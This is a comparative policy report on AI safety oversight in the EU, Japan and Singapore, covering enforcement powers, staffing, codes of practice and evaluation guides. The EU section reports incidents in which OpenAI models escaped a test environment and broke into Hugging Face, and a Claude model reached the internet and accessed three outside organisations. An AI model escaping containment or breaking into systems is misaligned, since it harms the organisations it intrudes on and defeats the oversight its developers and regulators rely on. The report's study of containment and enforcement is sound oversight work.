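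The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also makes organisations assess the risks of using personal data before they use it. National authorities can fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month.

Both traditions suggested that the EU would impose legal duties and fines. The product tradition also suggested that companies would do the testing and officials would check it, while the data protection tradition suggested an independent regulator that treated privacy as a high priority.

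### The AI Act's rules and their precedents

Under Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced in the legal archive ETO AGORA, the law's purpose is to support a well-functioning internal market and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Act's rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, closely follow product law. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, sometimes by a notified body. Data protection law had more influence on the requirement that some organisations assess how a system affects fundamental rights. These organisations can refer to their GDPR impact assessments to avoid repeating work.

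The rules for general-purpose models have a wider range of precedents.

| Rule for general-purpose models | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Duties attach to placing a model on the EU market | Product safety law |
| Technical documents for authorities and for businesses that build on the model | Product safety law |
| Withdrawal or recall | Product safety law |
| Fines as a share of worldwide turnover | Data protection law, which took the idea from competition law |
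| Companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Digital Services Act of 2022, on online platforms |
| The Commission investigates and fines companies directly | Competition law and the Digital Services Act |
| Binding commitments that can end a case | Competition law |

A recital of the Act (available on Springlex) also gives providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market, procedural rights from the EU's 2019 regulation on checking products already on sale.

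Data protection authorities did not get the main role, although Italy's had acted against a chatbot before almost any other regulator. Experience with the GDPR may have counted against them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the GDPR across 27 national authorities. Central enforcement is also less independent, because the Commission is a political body that both promotes and supervises the European AI industry.

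### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, with strict rules for exam-marking software and almost none for spam filters. It largely ignored general-purpose models, which fit badly into this scheme because they have no single purpose.

National governments added general-purpose AI to their joint position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, though they had been discussing it for about a year. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of what it called foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these developers instead. Two European companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models at the time. The compromise reached that December put basic duties on all providers and stricter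 ones on those with the most capable models, and left the details to a code of practice.

Legislators turned to these models so quickly because of ChatGPT's success, but they could write binding rules within about a year only because they already had a half-finished AI bill. That bill came from the older habit of regulating products through EU-wide law.

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The office has no separate legal existence. It is a function of the Commission, and any reference to it in the Act means the Commission, according to the definition that accompanies *Article 92*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the Act. Bonini (2024) reported that the office officially launched at the end of May and was due to start operating on 16 June. Its aims then included promoting research and innovation as well as implementing the new law.

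### The threshold and the duties

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

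The threshold is practical because a company can estimate this figure before training begins. But it measures the computing power used in training rather than danger, and a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one may be very capable. According to its published questions and answers, the Commission can therefore designate other models, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. It also confirms there that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

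Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

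The law therefore makes the developer the first tester of its own model, as product law does.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "assess and reduce systemic risks", an instruction too vague for an engineer, into procedures. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but none on privacy.

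The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Signatories write a framework that sets out in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against it, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. They send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators.

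Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the duties behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code works much like technical standards in product law, where a manufacturer can choose its own method but has an easier time if it follows the standard.

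### Requests, evaluations and orders

The Commission's consolidated text of the Act shows the law as it has stood since 27 July 2026, including Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, which form a sequence.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what it wants and the deadline.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so if the documents are insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can appoint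 outside experts to evaluate the model and can request access to it, including its source code.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) define access broadly. It can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The European Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. Before appointing an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. On paper, the Commission can insist on deeper access than the UK institute or the US centre can.

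Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. But the drafting leaves a gap, because the clause on legal duties covers the basic obligations in Articles 53 and 54 and omits the four extra ones for the most advanced models in Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not by itself make a model safer.

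### A worked example: refusal of access

If a provider with annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion refused to let the Commission examine its most advanced model, the Commission could proceed as follows.

1. Officials discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with it in a "structured dialogue". This step is optional.
2. They request documents under Article 91 and conclude that the answers are insufficient.
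3. The AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision gives reasons, a deadline, the technical means of access and the possible fines.
4. The deadline passes. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
5. If the Commission finds that the company refused intentionally or negligently, it can impose a fine.
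6. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here 3% is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% (€200 million here) for refusing access, but Article 101 lists refusal among the infringements subject to the 3% ceiling.

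A determined company might pay the fine and still refuse access. Article 101 contains only a passing reference to periodic penalty payments and sets no daily rate. Without access, the Commission may be unable to complete the evaluation it needs before it can request safeguards. It could instead ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, if it considered this necessary and appropriate.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission had given itself this power through procedural rules.

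### The amendments of 2026

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 under the name Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the regulation took effect on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text.

The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The duties of model providers, the Commission's powers over models and the start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The amendments did affect the Code of Practice, by replacing the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU with a published assessment of whether the code is adequate.

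The office has also gained sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question employees. At an earlier stage of the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers with those in competition law.

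The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the companies behind these systems, or about €2.7 million a day for the company in the example. So a provider that refused access to its model could still face an inspection over its chatbot, but only to check compliance with the rules for systems.

### Staff and contractors

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary reply before the powers took effect that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office had passed 100 staff about a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

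Safety is one of the office's six units. The others deal with regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for public benefit. Most of the office's staff work in these other areas, and their work includes promoting AI. The safety unit is larger than the whole US centre but has less than half the technical staff of the UK institute, and it has to prepare legal cases as well as tests. Commission posts are normally open only to EU citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who have worked at American and British developers.

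The office buys much of its testing expertise from contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and wider social risks. The contractors hold workshops on how harm could occur and develop evaluations for those scenarios.

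FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply descriptions of possible attacks, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its partners, SecureBio, had already won a contract from the US centre to develop biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Regulators with very different powers may therefore use tests developed by the same specialists.

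The Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026, is another source of expertise. On 9 October it held a special meeting on recent losses of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Christoph considers the office significantly underresourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit. The Digital Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but this funding is subject to the normal budget procedure, so the clause guarantees no particular sum.

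The current staff can probably send requests, read the replies and pursue one or two serious cases, but they could not fully evaluate every leading model. The law does not require them to, since providers do the routine testing. Officials still need enough skill to notice when a company's tests are weak.

### The first requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission said it would continue to rely first on technical discussions with companies and use its new powers where those discussions fell short.

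The Commission still moved quickly. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. This was its first regulatory step under the Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) adds that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The safety unit has little more than one staff member per recipient.

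In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

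Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

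*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine, and an investigation might end without one. But the requests already show a difference from Britain and the US, because the Commission could demand better documents and threaten a penalty when the voluntary ones proved inadequate.

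### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The two cases may depend on a research exemption. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act over incidents that happened during tests.

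The exemption is sensible because researchers often have to build and test a system before anyone knows what it can do, and a law that treated each experiment as a product launch would burden universities as well as companies. The legislators were also regulating a market, which an unreleased model has not yet entered.

The argument for the Commission starts with Article 55, which obliges providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers has reached the real world, but an accidental escape does not count as such testing, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

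Stanciuc reports a narrower route. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine how a company manages risk and treat the escape as evidence that it does so badly. This route looks stronger if the company had released the model, or a closely related one, before the incident, and weak if the model never leaves the laboratory.

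The outcome matters beyond these two companies because developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release. If the exemption covers that period, the EU could have the strongest access powers of the six jurisdictions but be unable to use them when testing would help most. The amendment now before the British Parliament may have a similar limit because it depends on essential services using a model.

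### The case against the legal model

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act's requirements. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the uncertainty is real, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the first major cases.

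Smith's point about delayed model releases applies even more to the EU than to Britain, but the AI Act did not cause all of the delays. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection authority, before the AI Act became law. European users still bear the burden of all these rules together, whichever law caused a particular delay.

Speed is a harder problem. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act, a team that had more staff and long experience of competition cases. That team opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years. The Commission's best options for acting faster are interim measures and binding commitments. A company can offer commitments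 during the dialogue and end a case without years of litigation. Nobody yet knows how well either option works for AI.

Christoph also warns that the system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. Something similar happened under product safety law, when the French company PIP sold breast implants containing industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality system, because the inspectors relied heavily on documents PIP gave them. A regulator that depends on companies' own tests needs to be able to check some of them, and at the AI Office that work falls to the safety unit and its contractors.

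Defenders can point out that legal powers have not ended cooperation so far. Most leading developers signed the Code when the Commission could not yet fine them, and they took part in technical discussions for a year. Fear of later penalties probably encouraged them. Cooperation will be harder from now on, because anything an engineer tells the AI Office in an informal meeting might prompt a formal request.

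### Older powers and a newer list of risks

The AI Office has the legal duties, documentation and fines that would be expected from the EU's regulatory tradition. Product safety law explains who does the testing, and competition and platform law explain why the Commission enforces the rules itself. Data protection law influenced the form of the fines but had little effect on what the office evaluates. As in Britain, privacy specialists did not set the testing programme.

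The list of risks has a different origin. Officials who regulate toys or personal data have not traditionally dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The same risks dominated the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a month before negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models. Imitation of the British and American governments is a reasonable explanation, though EU officials may also have taken the list directly from the researchers who influenced those governments. Manipulation and the wider social risks are closer to the EU's older concern with rights and democracy.

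Politics changed the rules less than predicted. The Commission that took office after the 2024 elections made simpler regulation a priority and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but it kept those for frontier models. The power to investigate began on 2 August 2026, a date the Act had set two years earlier, so the summer's incidents did not create it. They did influence how officials first used it, which was to ask how companies contain their models. The EU has both a large market and a long habit of regulating it, so the effects of bargaining power and tradition remain hard to separate.

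## Japan: guidance for industry under soft law

In the years before 2023, Japanese ministries wrote AI guidelines that carried no legal penalty, a form of soft law. Ichikawa (2025) lists several examples. In 2019 the Cabinet Office published principles for human-centred AI, and the communications ministry published guidelines on using AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs industrial policy, followed with a policy report in 2021 and practical guidelines in 2022. The 2021 report, which METI wrote with experts from companies and universities, concluded that binding rules for AI in general were unnecessary for the time being.

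Other parts of government also made it easy to adopt AI. Since 2019, copyright law has let companies copy protected works to train AI, within limits. In June 2023, two months after Italy's data protection authority issued an order against OpenAI, Japan's authority only warned the company about collecting sensitive data.

The one stricter precedent was the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which lets the government screen important equipment before power companies, banks and other operators of essential services install it.

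### The Hiroshima process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used its May summit in Hiroshima to start talks on common rules for generative AI. These talks, called the Hiroshima AI Process, produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which G7 leaders endorsed on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Under the code, which is voluntary, developers should test their models for risks such as self-copying and help with weapons or cyberattacks, and publish what they find.

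The process continued after the presidency ended. By May 2025, 19 companies had joined its reporting scheme, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute's introduction to its work. These companies answer questions about how they manage risk, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the answers.

Most of these precedents suggest an institute close to METI that would write guidance with companies and leave them to apply it. The 2022 law instead suggests one that would check foreign AI for hidden weaknesses before essential services use it.

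### A small office with many supervisors

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which runs the national examinations for IT engineers and collects reports of software flaws. METI and the Digital Agency oversee the host agency. The Cabinet Office and twelve ministries and agencies, including those for defence and agriculture, help steer the institute, and five public research organisations are partners.

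According to Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), the institute's three tasks are to research safety standards, study evaluation methods, and cooperate with foreign bodies such as the British and American institutes.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff, in six teams for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says that civil service pay makes it hard to recruit specialists, and that decisions are slowed by the many partner organisations' different rules for handling information.

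In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for expanding the institute's staff to 200, to match the UK institute. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from April for strengthening the institute, sets lower targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Ministries were to lend 13 officials. The largest group, of five, would work mainly on guidelines for particular sectors.

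The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen (about $55 million) in the next supplementary budget to strengthen it. The second sum is more than five times what Congress gives the US centre each year, though it is a one-off and part of it pays for robot safety research at another public laboratory. Industrial policy still receives far more money. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that a domestic AI model will receive 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 alone, about 44 times the 8.8 billion yen set aside for the institute.

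### The two guides

In September 2024, the institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety and a guide to red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. It revised both in March 2025. The guides are for companies that develop or sell products built on language models. Most of these companies use another company's model. The evaluation guide covers ten qualities.

| Quality | What a company checks |
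|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Whether the product helps with crime or terrorism, or produces offensive text |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Whether it states falsehoods or improperly steers users' decisions |
| Fairness and inclusion | Whether its output contains harmful bias, and whether all intended users can understand it |
| High-risk and unintended use | Whether it causes harm when people use it for something else |
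| Privacy protection | Whether it handles personal data properly |
| Security | Whether attackers can extract secrets or change its behaviour |
| Explainability | Whether people can see the grounds for an output |
| Robustness | Whether it stays reliable when the input is unusual |
| Data quality | Whether the data behind it are accurate and balanced |
| Verifiability | Whether someone can check the model and its data afterwards |

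Fairness and privacy therefore have their own entries. Dangerous capabilities do not, so a request for help with a chemical weapon would come under toxic output, which also covers insults. The UK institute dropped bias from its priorities in 2025, and the US centre lists neither bias nor privacy among its risks. In Japan, the ministries' AI principles have included both fairness and privacy since 2019. The data protection regulator had little influence on their inclusion, since it is not one of the bodies that steer the institute.

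The company's own developers and managers do the evaluation. They choose the entries that matter for their product and test it during development, before release, and while customers are using it. Some checks are automated, and others are reviews of documents and procedures.

Red teaming has three stages. The company first forms a team that includes security specialists and people who know the business, and decides which parts of the system the team may attack. The team then lists what could go wrong, works out how an attacker might cause it, and tries those attacks. Finally, the team reports the results, and the company fixes the problems and tests again. The 2025 revision added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype system.

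### One item in practice

Suppose a recruitment company has built a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. To check the tool for fairness, the company could write 200 applications and make two copies of each, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. It would then run all 400 copies through the tool and compare the recommendations for each pair.

In this invented example, the tool treats both copies alike in 166 pairs, recommends only the man in 26, and recommends only the woman in 8. If names made no difference, the 34 unequal pairs should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The staff should conclude that the names matter. They might remove names before the tool reads an application, then repeat the test with new applications, because hobbies or schools can also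 reveal a person's sex.

The company decides for itself how much bias is acceptable and whether to release the product. It doesn't have to report the result to anyone.

### Tools and sector groups

Many companies lack the expertise to turn a general quality such as robustness into test questions. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free tool with ready-made test items and data based on the two guides. Companies can change the code to suit their products. NEC and other contractors built the tool, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, and the institute published it under its own name. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

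The institute also brings companies together in groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard), which have more than 30 member organisations. It helps METI update the national AI guidelines for business, supplies officers for international standards committees and has written a handbook for companies' chief AI officers. A separate project is developing safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. These would complement foreign tests, because a model can refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Japanese.

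### What the AI Promotion Act asks of companies

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for it: Japan was slow to develop and use AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. The Act set up a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and required a national AI plan.

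Japan's AI law places light demands on companies. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains the two main provisions. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government collects information, studies cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Neither article carries a penalty, so a company can decline to answer questions, test a model or follow the advice. Privacy, copyright and other laws still apply.

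The Act gave the institute no power over companies. It affected the institute instead through the national plan of December 2025, in which the government promised to double the institute's staff and start technical evaluation of models. The Cabinet Office's draft would also have the institute support investigations under Article 16, work that is closer to enforcement than writing guides.

### The draft amendment of 2026

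By the autumn of 2026, the government had found that some companies would not cooperate with its inquiries. A working group recorded this in an outline for a new law on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). It did not name the companies.

The outline covers only providers of highly capable AI that could cause serious disruption, through misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism or through unexpected behavior. This includes foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. Covered providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's questions. Officials could recommend further measures and then order them. The government could punish a company for ignoring an order or failing to report, but not directly for having poor safeguards. The institute would have a larger role, which the outline does not define.

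The working group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch argued that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google opposed any duty that would apply before release. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), officials presented an outline of the bill on 27 November but had not yet submitted the bill to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports maximum penalties of 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals.

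If those figures are right, they match the penalties in Japan's data protection law for disobeying the regulator's orders. Under that law, the regulator generally issues advice, then a recommendation, then an order before any penalty applies. Even a binding AI law would therefore leave room for regulators to try persuasion first, as they usually do in Japan.

### Wide guidance and borrowed tests

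The best argument for the institute's approach is that most companies don't develop frontier models. They connect an existing model to their own data and customers, and many failures happen at that stage. A model that has passed every test in London can still give a patient the wrong dose if a hospital connects it to outdated records. Testing frontier models covers a few dozen products, while a good guide can help thousands of companies.

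Japan also has a particular need to reassure cautious companies. *AISIへの期待*, a talk by a Cabinet Office official (齊藤, 2026), cites surveys from fiscal 2024 in which 55% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 91% in the US. If Japanese companies are holding back partly because they fear unknown risks, practical guidance could increase both safety and adoption.

But it is unclear how many companies use the guides. The task force and the sector groups have a few dozen member organisations, many of which were probably already interested in safety. The companies that most need a fairness test may be the least likely to run one voluntarily.

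The main criticism of the institute comes from Japan's own Cabinet Office, which judged in April 2026 that it could not yet build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, and that it did not look for backdoors or deliberate political bias. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, which had left the institute producing only guides for companies. A Japanese bank that follows every step in those guides still has to rely on the developer or a foreign government for assurances about the underlying model.

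Using other countries' tests makes some sense, because a staff of 30 could not repeat the UK institute's work and would gain little by trying. But it is risky, because the results could stop coming. The UK institute lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, which would have affected any country that relied on its findings. Foreign testers also have little reason to check how a model handles Japanese medical terms. According to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), the government wants to reduce its reliance on other countries' AI. Relying on their evaluations would fit badly with that aim.

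### A British name for Japanese work

Japan borrowed the idea of an AI safety institute from abroad. METI's launch notice, reproduced in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, describes the institute as a response to "growing international interest in AI safety" and mentions no domestic need. The institute's name and launch date also suggest imitation.

For two years, however, the institute mainly wrote guidance for ordinary businesses, whereas imitation would have meant adopting British and American methods with few changes. Japan borrowed more from abroad later. In December 2025 the ruling party proposed the UK institute as the benchmark for staffing, and the April plan compared three foreign approaches to combine their strengths: testing by government experts in Britain and the US, law in the EU, and open tools and research communities in Singapore, Canada and South Korea.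 This was closer to learning than to imitation, because by then Japan could see how the other bodies had worked.

The limited resources that the Cabinet Office complained about may help explain why the institute wrote guides instead of testing models from the start, so the guides alone are weak evidence for the influence of regulatory tradition. But the government chose the small budget while spending heavily on AI development, and METI had rejected general binding rules in 2021, before any frontier developer was lobbying it about them. The older priorities also remain in the plans for the new money, which include guidelines for more industries and a possible certification scheme, alongside tests of whether models help with chemical and biological weapons.

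Weak bargaining power would also have led Japan to rely on guidance. It may explain the 2026 change better than regulatory tradition does, because the government began to seek legal powers after companies refused to answer its questions. However, the institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, before it had much testing capacity to offer.

Politics explains the timing of the expansion. Takaichi ordered it within two months of taking office, whereas the institute's work had changed little under her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba. Shocks also mattered, and Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that in June 2026 the government was already revising its six-month-old AI plan with Claude Mythos in mind. The plan to evaluate foreign models for misuse also brings the institute closer to the precedent set by the 2022 economic security law,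 which had little visible influence on its first two years.

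## Singapore: testing tools built on data protection practice

Singapore's first national guidance on AI came from its privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The PDPC circulated a discussion paper in June 2018 and published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. Singapore's AI safety institute continues the work the PDPC started, whereas privacy regulators in Britain, the EU and Japan had little say in what the new AI bodies there would test.

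The framework was voluntary and based on two principles, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) explains. Companies that use AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and their AI should serve people's interests. A company decides how closely staff should supervise a system by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For example, a shop's product recommendations can run unattended, but a medical diagnosis needs a person to approve it. PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) was also meant to "provide greater certainty to industry players and promote the adoption of AI", aims that privacy regulators rarely have.

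### Why a privacy regulator chose voluntary tools

The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 balances people's right to protect their data against organisations' need to use it for reasonable purposes. Unlike Europe's independent authorities, Singapore's data protection commission has been part of a larger agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), since 2016. IMDA regulates telecoms and media, but it also funds research and helps companies adopt digital technology. It describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler".

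The commission had enforcement powers. The month it published the framework, it fined a public hospital group and its IT provider a combined S$1 million over the theft of 1.5 million patients' records. But those powers cover only the misuse of personal data, so they would not apply when a model gives dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data.

By then the commission had also moved towards what it called accountability, in which companies show that they manage data well instead of only following set rules. Its Data Protection Trustmark, also introduced in January 2019, goes to companies that pass a check by an approved outside assessor. Singapore later used voluntary adoption, documentary proof and outside assessors in its AI testing too.

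### From a toolkit to an institute

In 2020 the commission and IMDA issued a second edition of the framework and a self-assessment guide they wrote with the World Economic Forum. A self-assessment proves little to a customer. In May 2022 they released AI Verify, software that tests a company's model against the principles.

The Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University a week later. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists the centre's original subjects as privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it, and ways to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy. On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

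According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the university's centre does the technical research, while the regulator, IMDA, sets policy, represents the institute abroad and works with the centre on testing. The toolkits and pilots for companies come mainly from IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, so much of what outsiders credit to the institute is the regulator's work.

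IMDA and the National Research Foundation have funded the centre since October 2022 through a grant of S$50 million (about US$35 million at the time). Although the grant also pays for privacy research and training, it totals less than half of what the UK institute receives in one year. The centre's goal of "nurturing 100 R&D talents" is a target for training, not staffing. Its executive director in late 2024 was Lam Kwok Yan, an associate vice president of the university, so an academic ran the institute while officials handled policy.

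Neither the centre nor IMDA can order a developer to hand over a model. Singapore has no law that directly regulates AI, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker run by the law firm White & Case.

### A loan model in AI Verify

AI Verify covers eleven principles, including fairness, robustness, security and human oversight. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem* describes the toolkit's two kinds of check. Staff answer process checklists and attach evidence such as policies, minutes or training records. They also run technical tests for principles that software can measure.

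Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. For fairness, the checklist covers how the bank chose the groups to compare and who approved that choice. The technical test then runs inside the bank's own systems, so customers' data stay there. The test needs the model, a set of past loans with known outcomes, and a characteristic to compare, such as age.

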